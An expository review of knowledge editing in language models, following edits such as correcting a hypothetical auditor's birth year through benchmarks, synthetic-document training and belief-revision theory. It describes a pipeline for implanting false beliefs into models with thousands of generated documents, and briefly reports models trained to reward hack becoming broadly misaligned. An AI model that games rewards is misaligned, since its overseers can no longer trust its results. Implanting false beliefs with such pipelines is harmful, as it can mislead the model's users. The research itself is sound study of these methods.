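*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on how an edit should change the answers to questions that chain several facts together. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change, even though the edit didn't alter any facts about who is married to whom.

The chains have two to four links and come from Wikidata. Zhong and colleagues restricted them to 37 common relations and to well-known subjects, and threw out any chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall by itself. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it got any one of them right. Most of the benchmark uses invented edits that change one to four links in a chain. A separate part uses 1,868 questions based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as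 new heads of state. The main results come from 3,000 of the invented cases. Zhong and colleagues repaired this set in September 2024 because some of its edits contradicted one another.

For GPT-J, answering directly without writing out any intermediate steps, the results were as follows.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every single fact recalled | Chained questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
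| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% |

The third column shows that the models failed chained questions even when they could recall the separate facts. After a MEMIT edit, GPT-J could state every link, including the new facts, in 91.3% of the chains, but it answered only 7.0% of the questions that joined them. After ROME edits, Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, recalled 99.7% of the edited facts, but its score on chained questions fell from 30.2% to 6.9%. With the real changes, GPT-J recalled every fact that ROME or MEMIT had edited, but it answered only 0.3% of the chained questions, down from 34.3% before the edits.

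Zhong and colleagues concluded that the editing methods were "hard coding" new facts into the weights when they should have been integrating them with the model's existing knowledge. This is the original sceptical view, and the measured results support it for the methods of 2023.

### Questions that leave out the name

A defender of editing could reply that ROME and MEMIT were early attempts. AlphaEdit, which came two years later, disturbs the rest of the model much less. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) confirmed that on the standard checks it gets about 99% of edited facts right and more than 93% of paraphrases, across three models. If a careful edit were enough to correct the beliefs that depend on a fact, AlphaEdit's edits should correct them.

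Park and colleagues, who proposed the related method SUIT, tested AlphaEdit on RippleEdits with 100 edits to popular subjects. They do not name the model in the appendix that reports the scores, but they use an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 for the analyses in the body of the paper. AlphaEdit scored 1.000 on both aliases and preservation. It scored 0.482 on compositionality I, where the question names the subject and then asks for something about the new object, and 0.210 on logical generalisation. It scored 0.000 on compositionality II, where the question only describes the subject. SUIT scored slightly higher than AlphaEdit on compositionality I and logical generalisation, and also scored 0.000 on compositionality II.

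A score of exactly zero from 100 edits is suspicious, particularly because MEMIT scored 0.131 on aliases in the same table, a test it had passed easily in 2023. Something may have gone wrong in the MEMIT run. But *MetaKE* repeated the AlphaEdit test on all the popular subjects, with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and the compositionality II score was 0.0625. MetaKE's own method, which adjusts each target value according to what the weight update will achieve, raised this to 0.1016.

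The same weakness shows up on MQuAKE. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted two-hop questions by which of the two facts ROME had edited in GPT-J. The model answered 28.3% of the questions correctly when the edited fact was the first, whose subject the question named. It answered 3.9% correctly when the edited fact was the second, whose subject was the unnamed bridge between the two facts. When asked for each fact separately in that second group, it still got the first right 74.9% of the time and the edited one 79.7% of the time.

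AlphaEdit shows the same pattern on three newer models of 7 and 8 billion weights. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that the edited models correctly answered 30% to 58% of two-hop questions when the edit changed the first fact, and 6% to 12% when it changed the second.

The formula for the weight change predicts this, because a correction stored under a name applies much more fully to a close alias than to a description. When a question mentions only Paisley Park Records, the layer may never receive Prince's key, even if the model identifies Prince as the founder at some point.

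One remedy is to write the same fact into many layers, so that it is available at whatever depth the model uses it. He et al. tried this with ROME. Copies in six layers raised the score on questions that don't name the edited subject from 3.9% to 39.8%, which shows that the failure isn't inevitable. But specificity on CounterFact, a standard benchmark of single edits, fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became highly repetitive.

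Overall scores for weight editors have stayed low as well. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) tested several methods on the same RippleEdits subjects, after checking separately that each edit had been applied. On Qwen2.5-7B, ROME scored 0.145 and AlphaEdit 0.168. The paper's scoring differs from Cohen and colleagues', so these scores aren't evidence that editing has got worse since 2023. They suggest that AlphaEdit's gains on the standard checks have brought little improvement on RippleEdits.

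### What Anna Berg could expect

Suppose someone uses AlphaEdit to change Berg's year of birth from 1961 to 1971. The scores from Park and colleagues and the reproduction study's figure for the edited fact roughly indicate what would happen.

| Question | Closest test | AlphaEdit's score | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was Anna Berg born? | The edit itself | about 0.99 | Right |
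| In what year was Anna Maria Berg (her full name) born? | Subject aliasing | 1.000 | Right |
| Who was Sweden's prime minister in the year Anna Berg was born? | Compositionality I | 0.482 | Right about half the time |
| How old is Anna Berg? | Logical generalisation | 0.210 | Usually wrong |
| In what year was her brother's sister born? (naming only him) | Compositionality II | 0.000 | Wrong |
| Of which country is Anna Berg a citizen? | Relation specificity | 0.597 | Right more often than not |

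The table has no row for preservation because a person has only one year of birth. In the last row, the edit might damage the model's correct answer about Berg's citizenship, even though her citizenship has nothing to do with her age.

In places, the questions about Berg only loosely match the tests. The logical rules in RippleEdits mostly cover family ties, locations and similar relations, while working out an age takes subtraction, which could be easier or harder for a given model. Berg is also unknown, whereas these scores come from famous subjects. A different editing method would also fail on different questions. In Shi's runs on RippleEdits, models edited by plain fine-tuning correctly answered 76% to 80% of the questions that describe the subject instead of naming it, though there were at most 40 of these per model. They correctly answered 26% to 30% of the questions that ask for a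 further fact about the new object. A fine-tuned model might well get the birth year of Berg's brother's sister right and the prime minister wrong.

The benchmarks offer less guidance on the fraud claim, because their edits supply a new object and never simply withdraw an old one. Still, their result for descriptions suggests that a correction stored under "Anna Berg" may not change the answer when a club looking for a treasurer doesn't know her name and asks about "the auditor who gave evidence at the fraud trial". Neither benchmark scores probable consequences, such as whether she has retired, but a later test covers these by comparing edited models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

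### Could the model join the facts before the edit?

A low score counts against an edit only if the model could have answered the questions had the edit worked, and often it could not have. Before any editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in the MQuAKE chains but answered only 40.5% of the questions. It would presumably have done no better if it had learned the new facts in ordinary training, so ROME's 7.4% should be compared with about 40%, not 100%.

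The filters solve only part of this problem. They discard questions for which the model lacks a fact, but a model that knows two facts may still be unable to combine them. Cohen and colleagues say their filter requires the model to give the original answer to the test question itself, which would also check whether it can combine the facts. But their example checks only one of the facts needed (the new mother's children), and the official version of the test, as Shi applies it, also uses separate condition questions to decide which test questions to keep.

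MQuAKE's comparison of the same model before and after editing is more informative, since a general inability to chain facts would lower both scores. However, the original chains are true, so some of their conclusions may have appeared in GPT-J's training text, and the model could have produced them without combining facts. It could not do this for an edited chain in which James Watt created the film *WALL-E*, and that difference may explain some of the fall from 40.5% to 7.4%.

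Shi's chain-by-chain comparison separates the two possibilities better, at least for questions that name the edited subject. Before editing, the three newer models answered 51% to 54% of 213 such questions correctly. After plain fine-tuning, they answered 30% correctly, including only a little over a third of those they had gotten right before. After AlphaEdit, they answered 46% to 53% correctly, including 60% to 66% of those they had gotten right before. So when a question names the subject, a fact that AlphaEdit has written is nearly as usable as one the model learned in training. Much of the apparent failure of the edit, including the 0.482 on compositionality I, may be the model's ordinary difficulty with two-hop questions.

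Much of the objection therefore stands. If the edited model wrongly names the prime minister in Berg's birth year, the tester should ask the same question about people whose birth years the model learned in training, and blame the edit only if the model does clearly better on them. The objection is much weaker when the question leaves out the person's name. In those cases GPT-J could usually supply both facts, but it answered only 3.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.5% on unedited chains. If the model can work out who the brother's sister is, it will most likely still give her birth year as 1961.

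## The view that richer training can change what a model believes

A model rarely learns a well-known person's year of birth from a single sentence. Its training text states the year in encyclopedia entries and gives clues to it elsewhere, such as in a newspaper's "aged 43", a report of a fiftieth birthday, or a list of people who finished school together. The model is therefore trained on the year and much of what follows from it. An edit supplies only one sentence, perhaps in several wordings. Some researchers think this difference explains the low scores on RippleEdits and MQuAKE. They argue that a single statement is weak evidence, and that a model trained on enough varied text reflecting a new fact will learn it like any other fact.

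### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The most ambitious version of this idea is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared it with AlphaEdit and with putting the fact in the prompt. They wanted to measure belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They tested whether the fact survives a direct challenge, which it mostly did, and whether the model uses the fact elsewhere. TheAI's use of the fact elsewhere is the result that bears most directly on propagation.

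The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting evidence and likely consequences. The writer has to settle questions that a one-line edit leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the writer would have to decide whether Earth's year has a different length.

A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for each kind, writes the documents, and then criticises and revises them. Revision helps mostly by removing inconsistencies with the description and making the documents more explicit about the fact. Realism matters much less, and attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions makes almost no difference. This process produces 40,000 documents of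 about 500 tokens each.

Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion weights, on one pass through the mixture, using LoRA with an inner width of 64. They used the usual next-token loss but excluded a fixed tag at the top of each synthetic document. The tag and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on false claims about the drug Relyvrio could mention it when someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. They reduce such mentions but don't eliminate them.

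One of their side experiments suggests that the training text matters more than the size of the change to the weights. With an inner width of 1, the same as ROME's, LoRA did much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted facts strongly after ten. However, LoRA normally changes many matrices, while ROME changes only one. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve its results.

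### Smart ovens and bakery budgets

The main experiment implanted 24 facts, one at a time, nearly all of them false. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Three kinds of test checked whether the model used such a fact without being asked about it:

- **Downstream tasks** gave the model a practical job, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications** asked about something the fact would affect, such as safety rules about heat in commercial bakeries.
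- **Fermi estimates** asked for a rough calculation from guessed quantities, such as bakeries' budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled each answer as fitting the implanted version, fitting the true one, or ambiguous, and the researchers left out the ambiguous answers. For the comparison with prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the model.

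Both prompting and synthetic documents led the model to use the implanted fact in all three kinds of test, although both worked less well in the practical tasks when the fact was absurd. AlphaEdit generally failed. One of the false facts was a supposed 2018 discovery that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci ratios. When someone asked whether a master's course in finance should require psychology or more quantitative methods, the model trained on synthetic documents recommended psychology and cited the discovery. The AlphaEdit model went through the arguments for each and suggested a balance, without mentioning the discovery.

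This comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method stores short links between a subject and an object. Slocum and colleagues found it difficult to reduce a story with several parts to such links without losing the context that connected the parts. Anna Berg's year of birth fits the format, so AlphaEdit's scores on RippleEdits are a better guide to how it would handle her case.

A separate experiment tested the idea of thin evidence more directly by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and varying how many different prompts the researchers used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the description. Variety made little difference on questions about the fact itself, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in the indirect tests. So a model can be trained on a claim tens of thousands of times, answer direct questions about it correctly,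 and still make little use of it elsewhere.

### A golfer's decision and an inverse cube law

Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts into four classes by how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Class | Facts | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the training text ends before the event |
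| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event but not general knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible but is technically wrong |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The BRICS example illustrates the class but is not on the final list of 24. In reality, Johnson joined LIV. In the false version, he stays with the rival PGA Tour out of loyalty and gives up $200 million. With 10,000 documents, models already gave the implanted answer to most direct questions about facts in this class and the subtle one, while implantation of egregious facts kept improving as the number of documents grew.

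The probability the unedited model gave the false answer, when choosing between it and the true one, explained most of the variation in how well an implant succeeded (*r*² of about 0.6 on most measures). The model's rating of the claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

Both corrections to Berg's record belong in the same class as the golfer Johnson's decision. General knowledge about the world doesn't make 1961 a likelier birth year than 1971, and most auditors have no fraud conviction. If anything, her case should be easier, because the new claims are true. But the class contains only five facts, and Johnson's is the only one about a career choice.

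Besides plausibility, the need to override an existing association may also be an obstacle. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic documents to present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score) as acceptable behaviour. Their models then described it favourably. But when further training taught the models to reward hack, they still became broadly misaligned, which the documents should have prevented. Jose and Stastny found that synthetic documents steered later learning predictably when they added a new association, but unpredictably when they had to override an old one. Their experiment concerned an attitude, not a fact about a person. Still, correcting a stored falsehood always requires overriding an old association, in this case the model's initial belief that Berg is a convicted fraudster.

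### Background stories and multi-step questions

Even when trained on varied documents, a model may get little practice in using the new fact. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, make this practice part of the training. Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling, an invented person, is the chief executive of McDonald's. Another model writes a short story about his appointment. The model that will learn the fact then recalls other facts about McDonald's, such as its slogan, and writes questions that require both the new fact and a recalled one, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" An automatic filter removes questions that don't need the new fact.

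This example question starts from Sterling and doesn't name McDonald's, so an edit stored at the company's name would not help the model answer it.

The training itself uses two copies of the model. The teacher answers each question with the story in its prompt. The student learns to give the same answers, in nine cases out of ten without the story. If *c* is the story, *q* the question and *r* the response, training minimises

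*D*(*p*_θ(*r* | *c*, *q*) ‖ *p*_θ′(*r* | *q*))

where *p*_θ gives the teacher's probabilities, *p*_θ′ gives the student's, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. It is zero when the student answers without the story exactly as the teacher does with it. Unlike the objectives of ROME and MEMIT, this one also covers as many consequences as there are questions.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on FictBio, a new benchmark of realistic changes such as a new official or chief executive, and on the false edits in MQuAKE. These are the percentages of questions that Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, answered correctly when it reasoned step by step:

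| Training | FictBio, multi-step questions | FictBio, questions needing two or three new facts | MQuAKE, multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.6 | 20.8 | 14.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning on direct questions | 83.5 | 37.5 | 27.1 |
| Teacher and student, direct questions, answers only | 92.0 | 84.4 | 41.8 |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions, answers only | 94.4 | 99.0 | 43.6 |
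| Teacher and student, direct questions, with reasoning | 44.4 | 45.8 | 60.8 |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions, with reasoning | 89.8 | 58.3 | 83.0 |

AlphaEdit's scores are so low partly because the model recalled only 17.5% of its FictBio edits when it reasoned step by step. But when the model answered immediately, it recalled 96.5% of them and still got only 4.3% of the multi-step questions right.

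For realistic changes, the student did best when it learned only the teacher's final answers. For MQuAKE's false edits, it also needed to learn the teacher's reasoning. Without that, it could recall an edit while reasoning and then reject it. In one case, it recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, described this as fictional, and went back to what it had learned before.

The story also mattered. When Gao and colleagues gave the teacher only a bare statement of the fact, the students recalled less and made less use of what they recalled. This was because the teacher often noted in its reasoning that the fact conflicted with the real world but that the user wanted it used anyway. A student trained on such reasoning learns to treat the update as a temporary instruction for answering certain questions. At test time that instruction is absent, and the student still has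 the old fact. A story about the appointment is closer to how news normally reaches a model, so the teacher has less reason to doubt it.

Another of their benchmarks, ReCoE, is closer to Berg's case because some of its questions require comparison or subtraction. When answering immediately, the model trained on stories and multi-step questions got 86.9% of the comparisons and 83.1% of the subtractions right, while AlphaEdit scored 58.4% and 51.7%. These results are encouraging for questions about which sibling is older and how old Berg is, though ReCoE tests false edits rather than true ones like Berg's.

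### Passages that a model can recite but not use

Training on a passage of natural text does little by itself. In *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) edited models with short passages, including one about a songwriter called Elvin Penner. When they asked a LoRA-trained model which artists he had written hits for, it recited the passage from the beginning, giving the answer along with everything else in the passage.

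A second test used chains of facts from MQuAKE, with each new fact in its own passage. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the passages with LoRA, correctly answered 73.3% of the questions about single facts but only 32.0% of those that required combining facts. With another method, COIN, Llama 3.1 had a larger gap, scoring 75.7% on single facts and 12.0% on combined ones.

Their own method trains the model to use the new fact in text it writes itself. The edited model responds to a vague request such as "introduce X", while a copy of the original model, with the passage in its prompt, predicts each next token. Where the copy is confident about a token and the edited model is likely to miss it, the copy supplies the token. The edited model then learns to match the copy's probabilities across the whole response. In one run, the copy supplied 26.8% of the tokens in the first round and under 2% within three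 rounds. With this training, Qwen2.5's scores rose to 83.2% on single facts and 54.7% on questions that combined facts.

The gains shrank sharply when requests arrived one after another. On Qwen3-8B, the average of the two scores was 66.4% after a single request and 10.4% after a sequence of 50. Gao and colleagues saw only a modest decline with their method, but they divided their edits into just five batches.

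### Editing the consequences as well

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, work out what follows from an edit and write those facts into the model too. They found 3,120 candidate rules by searching Wikidata for relations that regularly occur together, then had a language model pick out the ones that hold in general. One rule is that a person's mother is the spouse of their father. In their example, an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, and the program prompts the model with "The spouse of Carol is". If the answer is Mary, the program adds (Alice, mother, Mary) to the batch, and MEMIT or another editing method writes both facts into the model.

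This raised the score on the logical generalisation part of RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7% for MEMIT and from 23.7% to 65.7% for LoRA, both on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3. MEMIT's combined score for the two kinds of compositionality rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. The method helps where a rule supplies the answer in advance, and the researchers chose their rules for the relations that RippleEdits tests.

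The rules can also introduce errors. If a father's spouse is his child's stepmother, the edit gives the child the wrong mother. Other rules don't specify whose parent should change, as with Prince's new sibling in RippleEdits. ChainEdit can generate both versions, but someone has to choose between them.

Berg's age is easier to derive, but an age written into the model goes out of date. A rule could turn her birth year into "Anna Berg is 55", which would be right at the end of 2026 and wrong a year later. A model that worked out her age from her birth year and the current date would not need another edit.

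### Inference or coverage

The difficulty with ChainEdit applies to some degree to all richer training. If the training text already contains the consequences of a fact, a model can give them correctly without inferring anything. Among 40,000 documents about Berg, some would surely give her age. The model would then have memorised her year of birth and her age separately, rather than inferring one from the other.

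This objection is hard to dismiss for synthetic documents, since the description they are generated from deliberately includes likely consequences. The experiment with varied documents doesn't settle the matter, because a wider range of documents would also state more of the consequences that the tests cover.

The scoring adds to the doubt. In the Fermi estimates, the researchers told the judge to count an answer as fitting the implanted fact only if it contained specific details from the false account. They left out answers that merely leaned in the right direction, which counted as ambiguous. The Fibonacci model's advice about the finance course easily meets this standard, since it names the invented researcher, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%, all taken straight from the description. The Fibonacci model did apply the account to a question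 quite unlike the training documents, which the AlphaEdit model failed to do. But it could have done so by recalling the account, without working out anything new.

In one published example, the models were asked to estimate the yearly tuition income of courses that combine psychology and finance. The model trained on documents gave $66 million, including income from research partnerships, and the AlphaEdit model gave about $23 million. The higher estimate was based on more students, higher fees and the partnership income, but on fewer courses (14 against 17), although a discovery linking psychology to trading should lead to more such courses. A single answer from each model can't show whether the false discovery influenced these assumptions.

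Some of the other tests avoid this objection. Gao and colleagues built each training question around one new fact and the model's older knowledge. The model got 99.0% of the questions that need two or three new facts at once right, although the training did not set out to teach those combinations. The students trained only on direct questions are even better evidence, because their training contained the new facts but no consequences, and they still answered 92.0% of FictBio's multi-step questions. The passages that Liu and colleagues used also kept the new facts apart, so the model had to combine them itself to score 54.7%. Rewording a question is not enough to avoid the objection, because the answer may still have been in the training.

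So models can infer consequences from facts trained into their weights, at least when the facts are realistic and the model can reason in steps. This supports the idea that corrections can propagate, but weakens the argument that they need rich training to do so. On FictBio, plain fine-tuning on direct questions reached 83.5%, within 11 points of the best method. Rich training made a large difference when a question combined several new facts or when the edit was implausible. Correcting Berg's birth year changes only one fact, and the change is plausible.

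There is also evidence that training on documents can change a model's opinions without changing how it acts on them. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on closely related questions, but not on more distant ones or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political preferences did affect a practical task. The topics differ from those of Slocum and colleagues, and the tests measured attitudes more than facts, but the result suggests that a model could stop calling Berg a fraudster and still advise the club against making her treasurer.

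A direct test would be to remove every mention of an age from the documents about Berg and then ask the model how old she is. For Berg herself, it might not matter whether the right answer came from inference or from the documents. But the documents cover only the consequences that somebody thought to include, and they are unlikely to cover an advisory question from a club she has never heard of.

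### The price of a correction

Generating the training text costs little compared with a legal complaint. Generating 40,000 documents cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano, not including the cost of training a 70-billion-weight model on them. Plausible facts need fewer documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 per fact, which would cost about $20 or $4 at the same rates. Slocum and colleagues also found that repeating 2,000 documents many times worked well for plausible facts, though this doesn't reduce the cost of training.

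The content of the documents is a bigger problem. The description behind the Fibonacci claim included invented researchers, studies and companies to make it convincing. If Berg were a real person, similar inventions would be new false statements about her, and training would instill them in the model. To avoid this, the writer would have to find thousands of ways to imply that she was born in 1971 without making up an employer, a quotation or a birthday party. Training on twenty million tokens about a private individual could also lead the model to mention her where it never did before.

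Withdrawing the fraud claim needs particular care. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. For plausible claims, the notice had little or no effect, and the models still took them up. The documents still presented the claim as true below the notice, so the result doesn't show what would happen with text that denies it throughout. But it suggests that attaching a correction to copies of the accusation could leave the accusation in the model. Writing about an auditor who gave evidence at a fraud trial and went back to work would probably be safer.

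## The view that a model may have no belief to revise

Saying that an edit failed to correct a model's beliefs about Anna Berg assumes that the model had beliefs about her, and that each further question has a right answer for the edited model to give. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) doubt both assumptions. They think developers will need editing to control what models treat as true, but they describe twelve problems with how researchers have set up the task. Some concern what a corrected model should say, and others concern whether a language model can revise a belief.

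### How to give up a belief

The best-known philosophical theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that contains everything that follows from it. Under this theory, anyone who believes that Berg was born in 1971 also believes that she was a child in 1980.

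The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways in which *K* can change. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences. Contraction removes a sentence *p*, along with as little else as possible, so that *p* no longer follows from what remains. Revision adds *p* and removes whatever contradicts it, which amounts to contracting by the denial of *p* and then adding *p*:

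*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Correcting Berg's birth year is a revision, but the fraud claim could be handled by either contraction or revision. Contraction would leave the model with no belief about whether a court convicted her. Revision by "Berg was never convicted of fraud" would leave it with the belief that no court did, which is what she wants.

Either way, the model may have to give up another belief too. Suppose it believes that Berg was a defendant in the fraud trial and that the court convicted every defendant. Together these imply that she was convicted, so the model can't keep both once it gives up that conclusion, and logic doesn't determine which to drop. The usual rule in AGM is to give up the less "entrenched" belief, meaning the one that explains less and is less useful in further inquiry. But the more entrenched belief may be the false one. If much of what the model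 believes about Berg depends on her having been a defendant, it will keep that belief and conclude that the court acquitted her.

Contraction, the removal of a belief, is a problem even in the formal theory. One of the theory's rules, Recovery, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything that was lost. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample about a man called George, which can be adapted to Berg. Suppose the model gives up the belief that she has a criminal record, and with it the belief that she is a convicted fraudster. It then learns that she was once convicted of shoplifting, which implies that she has a criminal record. Under Recovery, the belief that she is a convicted fraudster returns, because the model must have kept the conditional "if Berg has a criminal record, she is a convicted fraudster". Finding a plausible form of contraction without this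 rule is still an open problem.

Current models seem to have similar difficulty when the new information is given in the prompt. *AGM-Bench* tested seven of them on 2,400 invented scenarios. They nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they changed more beliefs than they needed to, including unrelated ones. Over several rounds, they also kept information that had been retracted.

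In AGM, belief is all or nothing. Bayesian theories assign each belief a credence, a number from 0 to 1, and have rules for how evidence should change it. Hase and colleagues use the Bayesian approach as their standard because, on the usual argument, someone who reasons this way can systematically do better than others at betting on events.

### What "not convicted" leaves open

Hase and colleagues show that a new fact can fit many possible worlds without showing which is correct. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, for example, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The researchers add that this is generally true of denials, so withdrawing a claim is a particularly difficult kind of edit. "Anna Berg was not convicted of fraud" is true if the court acquitted her, if she was only a witness, or if she had nothing to do with the trial.

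A Bayesian reasoner deals with this by striking out the world that the evidence excludes and rescaling the others so that they again sum to 1. With invented credences for a model that starts out nearly sure of the conviction, the result looks like this:

| | Before the correction | After "not convicted" |
|---|---|---|
| Tried and convicted | 0.90 | 0 |
| Tried and acquitted | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Witness at the trial | 0.03 | 0.30 |
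| No connection with the trial | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The model has updated perfectly on the correction, and it now assigns the highest probability to Berg having been tried for fraud and acquitted. That is false, and a club looking for a treasurer might still turn her down because of it. So a true correction can propagate fully and still leave a damaging falsehood about a person, if the correction covers only what did not happen.

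The outcome also depends on the credences in the left-hand column, which a tester rarely knows. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs. Two reasoners can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different beliefs. If a model believes that most Swedish auditors retire at 50, it should still guess that Berg has retired after learning that she is 55. That guess would be wrong because of the model's belief about auditors, even though the edit had worked. In 2024 Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked such beliefs before judging a model's answers.

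An edit also carries no information about who supplied the fact or on what evidence, because the editing program receives only a prompt and a wanted answer. A person would be more likely to believe that Berg was never convicted if the source were a court register rather than an anonymous message. Developers similarly want models to accept a developer's correction but resist a user who insists on a falsehood. Benchmarks don't usually specify which of these two behaviors they test.

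### Whose belief would it be?

Millions of people wrote the text that models learn from, and they disagree. On a view that Hase and colleagues take from the researcher Jacob Andreas, a language model is best understood as a simulator of these writers. On this view, the model has no opinion of its own about Berg. It can continue a court report as a court reporter would and a gossip column as a columnist would, and each simulated writer has beliefs only while the model is writing in that voice. An edit made with the bare prompt "Anna Berg was born in" does not specify whose beliefs to change. It might correct what the model writes in the voice of an encyclopedia but not in the voice of a columnist, which could be one reason edits fail to carry over from one context to another.

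Others treat a model as a database that people can query in ordinary language. A database does not aim to be consistent. If it gives Berg's birth year as 1971 and her age as 65, whoever maintains it is at fault for updating only one entry. On this view, ChainEdit is just doing proper maintenance when it writes in the consequences separately.

A model might have beliefs but no way to revise them. Models are first trained to predict a fixed body of text, and those that become chatbots are then trained on a fixed set of human judgements. Neither stage requires a model to work out what else must change when it learns a new fact. Hase and colleagues see no reason why editing, which is a few more steps of the same training, should set off a process that the model never learned. They do mention one contrary finding, that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved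 informative.

The models that Gao and colleagues trained only on direct questions could still combine the new facts with older ones. That is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic form of this argument or with the database reading. Even if those models have no beliefs, they can take in new facts in a usable form. The simulator reading is harder to rule out, because a test in a single question-and-answer format samples only one voice.

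### When a stored fact counts as a belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), by much the same group of researchers, takes up the philosophical question directly. It starts from the observation that something can carry information without believing it. A person can learn the capital of France from a dictionary, or learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything.

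They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world. But they object that a belief must also be the kind of state that is correct only if it is true. Someone who falsely believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. For a model trained only to predict text, the standard for its states is whether they help predict the text. If most of the text about Berg called her a fraudster, a state that led the model to do the same would meet that standard. So a model with this training alone generally has no beliefs, even if it has built an accurate picture of the world to predict better.

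Further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, being true becomes part of the function of the model's states, and Hofweber and colleagues think that such states might well be beliefs. The same could hold for a model trained on text that its developers chose because it was true. They admit that the first case has a weakness, because raters reward what they believe to be true. This weakness is serious for facts about a private person, since no rater is likely to know when Berg was born.

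For models that do have beliefs, they define credence from the answers to a yes-or-no question. Let as(*p*) be the total probability of all the ways of saying yes to "Is it the case that *p*?" and ds(*p*) the total for all the ways of saying no. The credence is

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Credence is calculated only from the yes and no answers, so evasive replies don't count. Suppose a model is asked whether Berg was convicted of fraud. It declines to discuss private individuals with probability 0.90, says yes with probability 0.08 and says no with probability 0.02. The model rarely repeats the accusation, but its credence that the accusation is true is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. The definition covers only what a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

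If a model has no beliefs, its statements about Berg could still do harm, but a failed correction would mean something different. Hase and colleagues point out that when an edit doesn't spread, the cause may be the editing method, a model that can't keep its beliefs consistent, or a model that is still reproducing its training text and was never aiming at consistency.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

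To have exact right answers, Hase and colleagues trained a model only on text they had generated themselves. They took 100,000 facts about 47,000 subjects from Wikidata and made some kinds of fact depend on others. For instance, where people studied affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. A program wrote ten plain sentences for each fact, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". At least six of the ten gave the main answer, and the rest could name something else. Other sentences called such statements true or false, or combined them with "and", "or" and "not". After five passes through the resulting 204 million tokens, a model with 83 million weights could recall more than 90% of the facts.

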